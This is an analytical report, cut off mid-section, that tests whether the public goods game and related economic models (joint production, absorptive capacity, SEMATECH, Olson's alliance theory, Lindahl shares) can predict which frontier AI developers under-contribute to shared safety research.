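# Free-riding and shared AI safety research: does the public goods game predict which developers under-contribute?

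## The question and the public goods game

The public goods game is an economic model of a group whose members each decide alone how much to pay towards something they will all enjoy. Everyone benefits, including those who paid nothing, so each player gains by leaving the contributions to others. If all of them reason this way, nobody pays and the group goes without. Economists have run the game with volunteers for decades, and writers on AI policy have borrowed it to explain why the companies that build the most capable AI models might do too little safety research. They argue that published safety research helps every company and that no company can see what its rivals spend on it, so each waits for the others to pay. It is unclear whether the game fits these companies, and even less clear whether it can identify which of them contribute too little.

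In this report, a developer is a company that builds frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lists six companies that signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls and audits in September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, but the other five are developers, as are Microsoft and several companies outside the United States.

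Developers share safety research most familiarly by publishing papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used 1,178 safety and reliability papers from January 2020 to March 2025 to compare five of these companies with six American universities. Developers also release open tools, such as software for testing what a model can do. They sometimes run joint evaluations, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes that evaluation and more ambitious ideas, such as pooling computing power. The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, also manages a pooled fund for independent research, which has paid out two rounds of grants, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page.

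Shared safety research means findings, tools, data or money for making AI safe that other developers can use. It excludes own-model safety work, which a developer does on its own models and does not release. A company could do a great deal of own-model work and share nothing, so a low contribution to shared research does not prove that a developer neglects safety.

A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop non-contributors from using. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) gives a stable climate as an example and contrasts it with goods that meet only one of these conditions. Ocean fish stocks are open to every fleet, but a fish caught by one fleet is no longer available to the rest. Any number of people can read an academic journal, but the publisher can exclude non-subscribers, so economists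 call it a club good. At first sight, a published method for detecting deception in a model seems more like the climate than like the fish or the journal. Ten developers can apply it as easily as one, and the developer that published it has no practical way to stop the other nine.

Free-riding means benefiting from a public good while paying little or nothing towards it. The philosopher Tim Juvshik (2023), in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, illustrates it with a city that wants a subway. Every inhabitant is better off if the city has one, but each is better off still if the others pay for it. (A ticket barrier would spoil the example by turning the subway into a club good, so it works best if one imagines a system that runs on voluntary payments.)

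### The linear game

The standard version of the game turns this into arithmetic. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (1999) used it in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, and their set-up is a convenient one to follow. There are n players. Each begins with an endowment e, chooses an amount g_i between zero and e to put into a common project, and keeps the rest. All of them choose at the same moment. Every unit in the project then pays an amount m to every player, whoever put it there. Economists call m the marginal per-capita return. Player i ends up with

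payoff of i = e − g_i + m × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_n), where m lies between 1/n and 1.

A unit of money that a player keeps is worth 1 to that player and nothing to anyone else. If the player gives it instead, they lose the 1 and receive m back, which leaves them worse off by 1 − m, since m is below 1. This loss is the same however much the other players give, because their contributions enter the formula as a separate sum that this player's unit does not alter.

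The group, however, gains from the same unit. Each of the n players receives m, so the group receives mn in return for the 1 contributed. Its net gain is mn − 1, which is positive because m is greater than 1/n.

The dilemma exists only when m is between 1/n and 1. If m were below 1/n, the project would return less to the group than it cost, and the group would do better not to fund it. If m were above 1, each player would contribute their whole endowment out of self-interest, so there would be no cooperation problem.

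A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. Giving nothing is a dominant strategy here, because each unit a player gives lowers that player's payoff by 1 − m, regardless of what the others give. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone, and the only one in this game is for everybody to give nothing. In most games, a player's best choice depends on what the others will do, so reaching an equilibrium requires each player to guess correctly. In the linear game, a player who knows m can work out that giving nothing is best without knowing anything about the others.

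The private loss, 1 − m, does not depend on group size. Adding a fifth player does not change the incentives of the first four if m stays the same. In *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, Isaac and Walker (1988) varied group size and marginal return separately in experiments, and found that larger groups were less efficient when the marginal return fell as the group grew. A larger number of AI developers is therefore not in itself a reason to expect more free-riding. The number would matter if each developer got less from a given piece of research when more developers used it.

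This example uses the values Fehr and Gächter chose for an experiment with people, which had four players, an endowment of 20 each, and m = 0.4. None of these values come from the AI industry. For simplicity, suppose each player gives either all 20 or nothing.

| How many of the other three give 20 | Payoff from giving 20 | Payoff from giving nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 20 |
| One | 16 | 28 |
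| Two | 24 | 36 |
| All three | 32 | 44 |

If all four players give their 20, the project holds 80 and each player ends with 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody gives, each keeps 20. If only one player gives nothing, that player keeps 20 and receives 0.4 × 60 = 24, for a total of 44. Whatever the others give, a player earns 20 × (1 − 0.4) = 12 more by giving nothing than by giving 20. Each player therefore has a reason to give nothing, but if all four do so, each ends with 20 instead of 32.

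The table also shows that when one player free-rides, the three contributors are still better off than with no project, getting 24 each instead of 20. Each would get 8 more if the fourth player also contributed. Three players could therefore profitably fund the project without the fourth, if they could hold one another to contributing. Two players would lose money by funding it alone, since each would end with 16.

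Giving "too little" means giving less than some benchmark, usually the efficient total, which is the amount of the public good at which the summed benefit of one more unit equals its cost. In the worked case, one more unit always brings the four players 1.6 in total and costs 1. The benefit never falls to the cost, so the efficient total is everything the players have, which is 80. This result depends on the payoff being linear. Research presumably has diminishing returns, with the first studies of a problem teaching more than the hundredth. If each player's return starts at 0.4 and falls by 0.0025 with every unit already in the project, the summed return starts at 1.6 and falls by 0.01 per unit. It reaches the cost of 1 when the project holds 60 units, so the efficient total is 60. Each player still does best by giving nothing, because no player ever gets back more than 0.4 from a unit of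 their own.

The sum in that definition covers only the players, so if the players are AI developers, it leaves out everyone else. Gan notes a similar limit in a model of how fast developers race. The coordinated pace in that model is the one that is best for the developers jointly, and it leaves out the interests of customers and other people whom a catastrophe would harm. If the benchmark also counted the public's benefit from safer AI, the optimal amount of shared safety research would be higher.

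### Zero from everybody

With identical players, then, the game predicts a contribution of zero from each of them. Repeating it a fixed number of times does not help. Fehr and Gächter had their participants play ten rounds and told them so beforehand. In the tenth round a self-interested player has no future to protect and gives nothing; everyone can foresee this, so nothing done in the ninth round can influence the tenth, and the same reasoning then empties the ninth, the eighth and so on back to the start. (Play with no known last round is another matter.)

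This is a strong prediction about the total, but it doesn't identify who is to blame. Measured against the efficient total of 80, all four players under-contribute by 20 each, but none under-contributes relative to its peers. The game as it stands can't single anyone out because its players all have the same endowment, return and cost. A claim that a particular developer is the free-rider must therefore rest on information from outside the game.

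The prediction is also false if taken literally, because developers do publish safety papers and pay into a fund. A defender of the game can reply that it describes a pressure on each developer that other motives partly offset, so the claim is that developers contribute less than the efficient total, not that they contribute nothing. That is a reasonable reply, but it means one has to know how strong those other motives are in each company before saying anything about which company gives less.

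### The free-rider argument in writing about AI

Juvshik wrote in the spring of 2023, shortly after thousands of researchers and technology executives signed an open letter asking developers to pause training models stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Juvshik considers AI research a clear case of the free-rider problem. If some companies paused, others would have a financial reason to carry on and get ahead, and they would later share in the benefits of the safer development that the pause made possible. Juvshik compares this with the Paris climate agreement, under which a country can benefit from other countries' emission cuts while making none. Juvshik concludes that good intentions are not enough, and that governments need enforceable rules with heavy fines or the power to shut down experiments that break them.

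For Juvshik, the public good is AI itself and the contribution is to stop work for a while, which differs from paying for safety research that others can use. In the example, a company that keeps training through a pause benefits from its rivals' caution and also overtakes them. The linear game includes only the first of these motives, because no player in it gains from another's falling behind. Gan's model is also about restraint. Each developer bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds, and also competes for a prize.

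Blomquist and colleagues, who include researchers from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, come closer. They argue that markets may under-provide AI safety because a company pays the whole cost of its safety measures but cannot capture all of the benefit. Companies, like states and research institutions, may then invest too little because they know they can benefit from what others invest. They count open-source evaluation tools, testing frameworks and safety protocols among the things that developers can share widely without loss. This is recognisably the public goods game, though they present under-provision and free-riding only as possibilities. They support the argument mostly by analogy with climate change and the supply of vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. They do not estimate what any developer spends or gets back, or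 name a developer that under-contributes.

They also have two worries about calling safety a public good. It could make free-riding worse, because a company that expects to have to give its results away has less reason to pay for them. And if everybody is responsible for safety, the few companies and states that could do something about it may feel less responsible. The second worry has an exact counterpart in the game with identical players, where everyone under-contributes by the same amount, so no one in particular is to blame.

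Others make the claim more briefly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the incentive to free-ride on others' investments among the collective action problems of AI safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) presents it as a strong suspicion that there is too little exploratory safety research, because such research has large upfront costs and much of its value spills over to people who did not pay for it. The paper infers this from how research in general behaves. Public grants are the standard answer, but the paper suggests that compulsory insurance might be another if the developers jointly owned the insurer, because forcing them to join it would in effect force them into a common research venture.

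The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It finds that companies may lack sufficient incentive to invest in research that reduces harm because much of the harm falls on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images made with AI. This is not free-riding, which requires another contributor, because a developer with no rivals would have the same incentive to underinvest. The two problems are easy to confuse because both lead to too little safety research, but they require different evidence. A developer whose customers sue when things go wrong might have a strong incentive to free-ride on others' research but little incentive to ignore the harm its products cause.

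A public goods analysis does not always predict free-riding. A 2016 article on the website of the research project AI Impacts used the economist Scott Barrett's classification of global public goods, which sorts them by what their supply depends on. Cutting emissions depends on the total effort of all countries. Deflecting an asteroid depends on the single best effort, and one capable country may well find it worthwhile to act alone. The article put the technical problem of making very advanced AI safe in the asteroid group and expected that, without a race, somebody would make a substantial attempt at it. It considered governments, not companies, but it shows that the prediction depends heavily on how contributions combine. Adding them up, as the linear game does, is a modelling choice that makes each contribution worth the same whatever the others have done. Blomquist and colleagues see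 a place for both patterns in AI safety: common standards for assessing models need many contributors, while a breakthrough in proving that software behaves as intended might need only one.

### The argument in five premises

None of these sources sets out the argument step by step. The argument, reconstructed to apply to developers and shared safety research, needs four premises to conclude that developers together contribute less than the efficient total, and a fifth to identify which developers under-contribute.

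1. Shared safety research is a public good among developers.
2. Each developer gets back less from its own contribution than the contribution costs it.
3. Developers cannot see one another's contributions, so they cannot reward or punish them.
4. Developers act as the model says.
5. Developers differ in some known way that the model can use.

A developer that contributes nothing still receives m only because the game assumes that the research is a public good. That assumption can hold only for research that has been released, and developers can choose not to release theirs. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* mentions one reason not to, which is that some safety findings would also help competitors build more capable models.

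Premise 2, the condition that m is below 1, is an empirical claim that could be true of one kind of research and false of another. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international scientific conference, points to research products that developers would find it in their own interest to share widely. If so, developers contribute these products out of self-interest, and there is no free-riding for the game to explain. The judgement that the total is too small also depends on the other limit, that the research is worth its cost to the developers taken together.

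People who make the argument informally tend to emphasize secrecy, but secrecy changes nothing in a single round of the linear game, because giving loses 1 − m whether or not anyone is watching. Premise 3, that contributions are hidden, is there to rule out an objection based on repeated play. If developers meet repeatedly and can see who gave what, they can make their own giving depend on what others gave, and then zero is no longer the only outcome that self-interest supports.

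On premise 4, Fehr and Gächter state that the standard model assumes each player cares only about their own material payoff and reasons correctly from the last round back to the first. Companies might fit this description better than volunteers in an experiment, because they have shareholders and finance departments. They might also fit it worse, because several developers have declared that they exist to make AI go well for humanity. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* cites such declarations but says that these developers are private companies with a reason to beat their competitors. A company's declarations and its incentives could both be poor guides to how much it will contribute.

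The first four premises could all be true and the game would still predict the same contribution from every developer. The fifth premise therefore requires developers to differ in a way that affects their payoffs. For instance, one developer may have more to spend, benefit more from each unit of research, or be able to do the research more cheaply. People outside the companies must also be able to find out what the difference is. If the prediction depends on private figures for costs and benefits, an observer cannot use it to work out which developer to look at.

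## Whether shared safety research is a public good

Premise 1 is that shared safety research is a public good among developers. Safety research is too varied for a single verdict, so it helps to ask whether particular pieces of it are rivalrous or excludable. A good is rivalrous if one developer's use leaves less for the others, and excludable if the supplier can keep out those who don't pay.

### Four pieces of safety work

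A published alignment method, meaning a way of training a model to do what its developer intends, is the case that best fits the free-rider argument, because any rival can use it without using it up. If the method gave its inventor a commercial edge, however, that edge disappears once everyone has the method. This is a reason not to publish, though it isn't rivalry in the economist's sense, since the method works as well as before. Some methods also need so much computing power, or so many paid human raters, that only a rich company can apply them.

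An open-source testing tool is software, often with a set of test questions, that anyone can download. Copying it costs almost nothing, and its owners give up the right to exclude anyone when they release it under an open licence. However, the questions become less useful if developers train their models on them, whether deliberately or because copies have spread across the web. The scores then stop measuring what they should, and comparisons between models become less informative for everyone who relies on them. To that extent the tool is more like ocean fish stocks than a stable climate. Maintainers can slow this decline by keeping some questions secret, but that makes part of the tool excludable.

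Suppose one member of an industry club confidentially tells the others about a trick that gets around models' refusals. All members can act on the warning at the same time, but non-members don't receive it, so it is a club good, at least until someone leaks it. Each extra recipient makes a leak to attackers slightly more likely, which is a reason to keep the club small. Unlike the publisher of a paper, a club can also respond to free-riding by expelling a member that receives warnings but never shares any.

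Safety work that a developer does on its own models and doesn't publish is fully excludable. The findings could help rivals without leaving less for the developer, so the work meets the definition of a club good, with the developer as the only member. But if the work stops a model from causing a disaster, rivals and the public benefit too, and nobody can exclude them from that benefit.

There are therefore two candidates for the public good, and writers tend not to distinguish them. One is knowledge about how to make AI safe, and the other is a world in which AI causes no disaster. Blomquist and colleagues use the phrase "AI safety" for both. They say that everyone should have access to safety knowledge, measures and practices, and they also suggest that the safe development of advanced AI might itself be a public good, like the eradication of a disease. A developer that makes very safe models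 but publishes nothing helps prevent disasters without adding to shared research.

Premise 1 is true of published methods and roughly true of open tools. If the good in question is knowledge, the premise is false for warnings shared only within a club and for a developer's work on its own models. Developers decide what to release, so they also decide how much of their research becomes a public good. The game can therefore explain under-contribution only if developers have a reason to do too little research or to release too little of it.

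### What comes back to the contributor

Premise 2 is that each developer gets back less from its own contribution than it puts in, which the linear game builds in by setting m below 1. But a contribution can also bring the contributor something that nobody else gets. A common example is shade-grown coffee, where the buyer gets the coffee and everybody gets the birds that live in the trees above it.

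Economists speak of joint production when contributing to a public good also brings the contributor a private benefit. Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, began by listing propositions that economists then accepted about pure public goods, which bring no such private benefit. These included the claims that free-riding grows with group size and that players who choose independently always end up with an inefficient result. Joint production weakens the case for expecting free-riding at all.

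Let b be the share of each unit's cost that returns to the contributor alone. For an AI developer it might come from a more reliable product, easier recruitment, a better reputation or lower liability. The payoff formula gains one term:

payoff of i = e − g_i + b × g_i + m × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_n).

A player who gives one more unit now gives up 1 and gets back m + b. Giving nothing is still the dominant strategy if m + b is below 1, but if m + b is above 1, the player does better by giving, whatever the others do.

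In the earlier example, four players had 20 units each, and m was 0.4. Suppose b is 0.7. A player who gives all 20 units gets 8 back through the project and 14 privately. The total is 22, which is 2 more than the player would have by keeping them. All four therefore give everything, although the project is as public as before. If b is 0.5, the same gift returns only 18, and all four give nothing. An outsider who cannot estimate b to within 0.2 could not say which outcome to expect, and b may well differ between developers.

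The jump is less abrupt if research has diminishing returns. Suppose again that b is 0.7 and that m starts at 0.4 and falls by 0.0025 with every unit in the project. Each player gains from giving until m reaches 0.3, when the project holds 40 units. The efficient total is still all 80, so the group contributes half the efficient amount instead of nothing.

This version also has no dominant strategy. If the others give 40 in total, a player should give nothing, and if they give 25, the player should add 15. Each player therefore has to guess what the rest will do, which was unnecessary in the linear game. The total of 40 can also be split in different ways. Four gifts of 10 are a Nash equilibrium, but so are gifts of 20 from two players and nothing from the others. Because the players are identical, the model cannot predict which of them will contribute.

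Training on human feedback shows how large b can be. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, partly to address the safety problem of giving an AI system goals that nobody can write down as a formula. OpenAI later used the method to make its language models follow instructions and as part of training ChatGPT, and other developers adopted it too. The method makes a model less likely to produce abuse or dangerous advice and much more pleasant to use. A developer that pays for human feedback today is therefore buying both safety and product quality, and may not separate the two in its accounts.

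That example is good evidence that developers will pay for some safety research out of self-interest, but weaker evidence that they will share it. A developer gets a better product and lower liability from using a method, whether or not anyone else has it, while its reputation for research and the recruits this attracts depend more on publishing. If all of the 0.7 in the worked case comes from use, the developer earns 1.1 on each unit whether or not it publishes. It will do the research, but the calculation includes no reason for it to release the results.

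The linear game treats doing research and releasing it as one act, but a developer decides on each separately. By the time it considers release, it has already paid for the research, so the main remaining disadvantage is the help that publication gives to competitors.

### Ordinary incentives to make a product safe

The private return depends partly on markets and law. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how this works in most industries. Buyers avoid products they know are dangerous, or pay less for them. Accidents damage the maker's reputation, victims sue, and regulators impose fines or stricter rules. If buyers and companies knew exactly how much harm to expect, and markets worked well, companies would invest the socially optimal amount in safety out of self-interest.

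Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, thought these incentives were weaker for AI. Few buyers can judge how safe a complex model is, just as airline passengers cannot inspect the software that flies the plane, and developers also find safety hard to measure. The people a model harms are often not its customers. If a court buys a biased tool for predicting reoffending, for example, the accused suffer. And because a company can lose no more than it owns, it may give too little weight to a disaster that would cause more damage than it could pay for.

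They also remarked that there was little regulation aimed at AI, which was fair in 2019, before ChatGPT and the European Union's AI Act. Their explanation for the pharmaceutical industry is less dated. Speed is valuable there too, but regulation, lawsuits and customers have made safety failures so expensive that companies do not usually cut testing to get ahead. On this account, b depends partly on policy, and a government can raise it.

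Askell and colleagues mostly assume that companies care only about profit, though they do not believe it. They use the assumption as a worst case because the other motives of people in these companies generally favour caution. They also warn that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can help make them so.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, worked out formally how much safety the profit motive buys. The paper models a provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use the model to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the cost, and the provider bears none of it directly. Events happen in this order:

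1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. The provider bargains with each firm separately over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much further safety training to do for its own version.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

Tsoy solves the model from the last step back to the first, assuming that everyone foresees the results of their choices. The provider's training makes the AI model safer for every firm, while a firm's own training helps only that firm. More training data always reduces the cost of accidents, but each addition reduces it by less than the one before.

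At step 3, each firm has a target level of safety and supplies whatever the provider has not. As the provider does more, the firms do correspondingly less, until they do nothing. The firms free-ride on the provider's work, but this never lowers the combined level of safety.

The target itself is higher than the one that would maximize the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, and it uses them partly to take customers from its competitors. It counts those customers as a gain, but for the industry they have only changed hands. Tsoy's formulas allow a worked case. Take four firms whose products are halfway between unrelated and interchangeable, and suppose that doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. Each firm then aims for about 41% more safety data than would maximize joint profit. Yet this is still about 6% less than would maximize what Tsoy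 calls market welfare, which adds the buyers' gains to the profits. The same firms therefore spend too much by one benchmark and too little by the other. (Market welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to the buyers, so it is not a full measure of the public interest.)

The provider earns money from safety because firms will pay more for a safer model, but each firm bargains to keep part of the gain. Suppose the two sides bargain as equals over a flat subscription, the value of the provider's data to the firms grows with the square root of its quantity, and the firms still do some safety training themselves. By Tsoy's formulas, the provider then collects only about a quarter of the safety data that would maximize the industry's profit. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid it to collect more, but each negotiates its own fee separately.

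In Tsoy's model, moving existing liability for accidents from the firms to the provider changes nothing, because the provider raises its fees to cover it. Additional liability encourages more safety training but also reduces investment, because it makes the whole business less profitable. The overall effect depends on how many of the accidents training can prevent.

The provider in this model represents a developer, and its safety training is work on its own model that benefits its paying customers but not its rivals. The results therefore bear on how much safety work developers will do on their own models, and suggest that the market only partly rewards it. Tsoy considers only everyday failures, such as toxic replies and bad advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. The main model has only one provider, but Tsoy argues that competition would lower the fees without changing the investment,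 as long as customers found it costly to switch.

### Helping a rival

A developer that shares a safety method with its rivals may strengthen them. In Tsoy's model, a firm's profit falls when its competitors' costs fall. In the four-firm case, a cost-saving method is worth about twice as much to a firm that keeps it to itself as it would be if all four firms had it. The formula describes travel agencies better than frontier developers, but if developers compete in a similar way, an inventor that published its method would lose about half of the commercial benefit.

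On the other hand, a safer rival is less likely to cause a catastrophe that would also harm the developer that helped it. Askell and colleagues observe that a company has some incentive to prevent a widespread harm if it also affects the company or its customers, but may still give that harm too little weight.

A profit-seeking developer would release a safety method if the lower risk of a shared catastrophe were worth more to it than the losses from helping competitors. Suppose a catastrophe would wipe out the developer's entire value, and giving rivals the method lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a thousand. Release is then worth a thousandth of the company's value to its owners, and they do better to keep the method if helping competitors would cost them more than that. This calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else, which could be many times larger than the value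 of one company. It also leaves out that the owners and staff would be among the victims, which may matter more to them than the share price.

The balance is likely to differ between kinds of research. A method that makes a model more reliable helps sell products, so a developer has good reason to invent it and to keep it to itself. A method that only reduces the chance of a rare disaster brings in few customers. Rivals that adopt it gain little commercially, so the developer loses little by sharing it, but it also had less reason to fund the work. The free-rider argument fits this second kind of research best because, with b close to zero, the developer's return is mostly its own small share of a benefit that goes to everyone.

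Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety research can also make models more capable, as human feedback did. If a method makes a rival's model more powerful as well as better behaved, sharing it could raise the risk of catastrophe instead of lowering it. A developer that withholds such a method may be protecting its profits, or it may be right about the danger, and the public goods game does not distinguish between these cases.

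### Research needed to use research

In the linear game, a player who gives nothing receives as much from the project as everyone else. With research, those who contribute nothing may benefit less. According to Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, firms do research partly so that they can learn from competitors, universities and government institutes. Knowledge leaking between firms can therefore encourage research across an industry, contrary to the traditional expectation that leaks would discourage it.

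A year later, in *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal named the underlying ability "absorptive capacity" and defined it as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They suggest that it depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. A paper on finding deceptive reasoning inside a model is free to read, but a company without anyone who has worked on the problem may not realize that the paper matters, or may fail to make the method work on its own model.

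This can make contributing the better choice when others contribute. When three of the four players in the worked example gave their 20 units, the free-rider received 24 from the project and ended with 44, against 32 for a player who joined in. If a player who does no research can use only 40% of what the others produce, the free-rider receives 9.6 and ends with 29.6, which is less than the 32 it would get by contributing. But if nobody else contributes, a player still ends with 8 by contributing and 20 by keeping everything. Both "everyone gives" and "nobody gives" are now Nash equilibria, so a player's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

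However, a developer can acquire absorptive capacity through research that it never publishes. The need to understand other people's work gives a company a reason to employ safety researchers and let them practise on its own models, but does not oblige it to share what they find. Absorptive capacity therefore makes a developer less likely to rely entirely on others' safety research and do none of its own, but the developer may still use what others publish without publishing anything itself.

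### SEMATECH

In 1987, fourteen American chip companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, were worried about Japanese competition and set up a consortium to share research. It was called SEMATECH, for "semiconductor manufacturing technology", and the US government paid about half of its budget of roughly $200 million a year. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes the consortium's rules and estimates its effect on members' spending.

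SEMATECH's rules were designed to limit free-riding. Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. At first, manufacturers that developed equipment with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year, and only members could license the consortium's knowledge for two years, so the research was a club good during those periods. The consortium later dropped both restrictions, but members could still buy the new equipment some months before non-members.

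Irwin and Klenow considered two explanations of why companies join such a consortium. Under the commitment hypothesis, they join to bind one another to pay for research that benefits them all and that each would otherwise leave to the rest, so members' total research spending should rise. Under the sharing hypothesis, they join to avoid duplicating research, so their spending should fall. Irwin and Klenow compared members with non-members in a sample of 71 companies between 1970 and 1993. They estimated that membership reduced research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales, at a time when members spent about a tenth of their sales on research. They took this reduction, about $300 million a year, as support for the sharing hypothesis.

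Research spending can fall either because companies free-ride or because they share research. Suppose fourteen companies each plan to spend $1 million on the same experiment. If they run it once and share the results, they spend $1 million in total and each learns as much as it would have alone. If each leaves the experiment to the others, they spend nothing and learn nothing. Spending falls by a similar amount in both cases, $13 million in the first and $14 million in the second. But only free-riding reduces what Irwin and Klenow call "effective R&D", the knowledge a company can draw on from its own research and the consortium's together.

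The two are also connected. Irwin and Klenow note that even the sharing hypothesis requires a minimum payment, since without one each company would contribute next to nothing and rely on the others. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, the economists Flamm and Wang report a stronger result from the theory of research cooperation. A joint venture produces more effective R&D than separate work if the companies agree on how much each will pay, but less if each company decides alone, because every member gets all the results and so has the most to gain from letting others pay. On that theory, pooling safety research without agreeing on payments could leave developers with less of it than if they had worked separately.

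Irwin and Klenow's estimates are less reliable than they first appeared. Flamm and Wang reexamined the data and found that Irwin and Klenow had swapped the headings on their results for research as a share of sales and research as a share of assets. When Flamm and Wang reran one estimate, a published reduction of about one percentage point shrank to a hundredth of a point. Their own estimates, from a larger sample over a longer period, varied considerably with the companies and years they included. They concluded that members' spending probably did fall somewhat, but that this could not show what kind of research the consortium did or whether it deserved a subsidy.

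They also doubted that sharing research always reduces spending. If two companies need the same three preliminary studies before starting their own projects, splitting the cost may make both projects worthwhile, and total research spending may rise.

The most persuasive evidence that SEMATECH benefited its members is that they kept funding it after the government subsidy ended in 1996, and contributed more than they had before. But better chip-making equipment benefits each member's own factories, so b was probably high, whereas research against rare catastrophes offers no such return. The lesson about spending applies more easily to AI safety. A developer that closes its own project on detecting deception after a rival publishes a good detector has cut its safety budget. An outsider who saw only the budget could not tell whether the developer was avoiding duplicate work or leaving others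 to fund the next detector.

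## Which developers contribute when stakes and costs differ

The linear game cannot predict which player will free-ride because its players are all alike, whereas AI developers differ in how much they gain from shared safety research. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that in a small group the member with the most at stake may gain enough from a public good to pay for it alone. The others then get it for nothing and have little reason to add to it. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small. By this reasoning, the AI developers most likely to free-ride are those with the least to lose from a disaster.

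### Three developers with unequal stakes

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, share a pool of safety research of total size G. The pool is worth 6 ln G to A, 3 ln G to B and ln G to C, where ln is the natural logarithm and the numbers 6, 3 and 1 measure how much each developer has at stake. Each unit of research costs 1. The logarithm gives the research diminishing returns, so when the pool holds G units, one more is worth 6/G to A, 3/G to B and 1/G to C.

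Acting alone, A would fund research until another unit was worth no more than its cost of 1, which happens at a total of 6 units. B would stop at 3 and C at 1. When all three choose for themselves, A brings the total up to at least 6, whatever the others give. At that total, another unit is worth 0.5 to B and about 0.17 to C, less than the 1 it would cost either of them. So in the only Nash equilibrium, B and C give nothing and A supplies all 6 units.

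The efficient total is 10 units, which is 4 more than the group contributes. Another unit is worth 10/G to the three developers together, and this equals its cost of 1 when G is 10.

Comparing each developer's contribution with its benefit share can show who is responsible for the gap. A developer's benefit share, which economists call its Lindahl share, is what it would contribute if each developer contributed in proportion to its own marginal benefit at the efficient total. At the efficient total of 10, another unit is worth 0.6 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.1 to C, so their benefit shares are 6, 3 and 1.

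| Developer | Gives in equilibrium | Net benefit in equilibrium | Benefit share | Net benefit if all pay their shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4.75 | 6 | 7.82 |
| B | 0 | 5.38 | 3 | 3.91 |
| C | 0 | 1.79 | 1 | 1.30 |

A already contributes exactly its benefit share. The total is too low, but only the two developers with less at stake contribute less than their benefit shares. B ends up better off than A, although it values the research half as much.

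B and C would both lose if everyone began paying benefit shares, because they now get 6 units free. They would agree to a smaller change in which A keeps paying for the first 6 units and the three split the cost of the next 4 at the same rates. A would then pay another 2.4, B 1.2 and C 0.4, and all three would gain.

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) describes a similar case in which two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, share a defence. Big Atlantis buys all of it and Little Atlantis buys none. Olson and Zeckhauser added that if a country becomes less willing to pay the more it has already spent, Little Atlantis may pay something, though still less than its share of the benefit.

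### The verdict depends on the benchmark

B clearly contributes too little relative to its share of the benefit, but other benchmarks give different results. The group is 4 units short of the efficient total, and since a unit costs the same whoever pays for it, efficiency alone is no reason to ask B rather than A for the missing units. B and C fall short of the average contribution of 2 by the same amount, although B has three times as much at stake. If A had publicly pledged 8 and the others had pledged nothing, only A would have broken a promise. If the benchmark is the contribution that best serves each developer's own interest, no developer under-contributes.

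Counting the public's benefit raises the efficient total without changing what the developers owe on the benefit-share benchmark. Suppose the research is worth 10 ln G to everyone outside the three companies. The efficient total doubles to 20, but the developers' shares are still 6, 3 and 1, and the public's share is 10. On this benchmark, taxpayers should pay for half the research. Someone who thinks companies ought to pay to make their own products safe will find that unacceptable, and needs a benchmark based on responsibility for the danger instead of benefit from the research.

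A developer's stake also depends on how likely it thinks a disaster is. Olson and Zeckhauser made the same point about allies of equal income, arguing that the one more worried about the common enemy ends up paying more than its share of the benefits. Suppose A and B would lose the same amount in a disaster, and B's stake is 3 only because it thinks a disaster is half as likely as A does. B's benefit share is then 3 by its own estimate but 6 by A's. A developer that dismisses the risk altogether has a benefit share of zero by its own estimate, so it can never contribute less than that share. A critic who accuses it of free-riding first has to show that it is wrong about the risk.

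Olson and Zeckhauser thought it pointless to lecture small allies about fairness, because small contributions served those countries' interests just as well as large contributions served the interests of large allies. Likewise, B may be behaving just as A would in its place.

### Unequal wealth

In the example so far, A pays for 6 units because of its stake, and would pay for the same 6 if it were twice as rich. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, analysed players who divide a limited budget between the public good and everything else they want. They showed that, under weak assumptions, there is a single Nash equilibrium. If the players have the same tastes and differ only in wealth, only those with wealth above a cut-off contribute.

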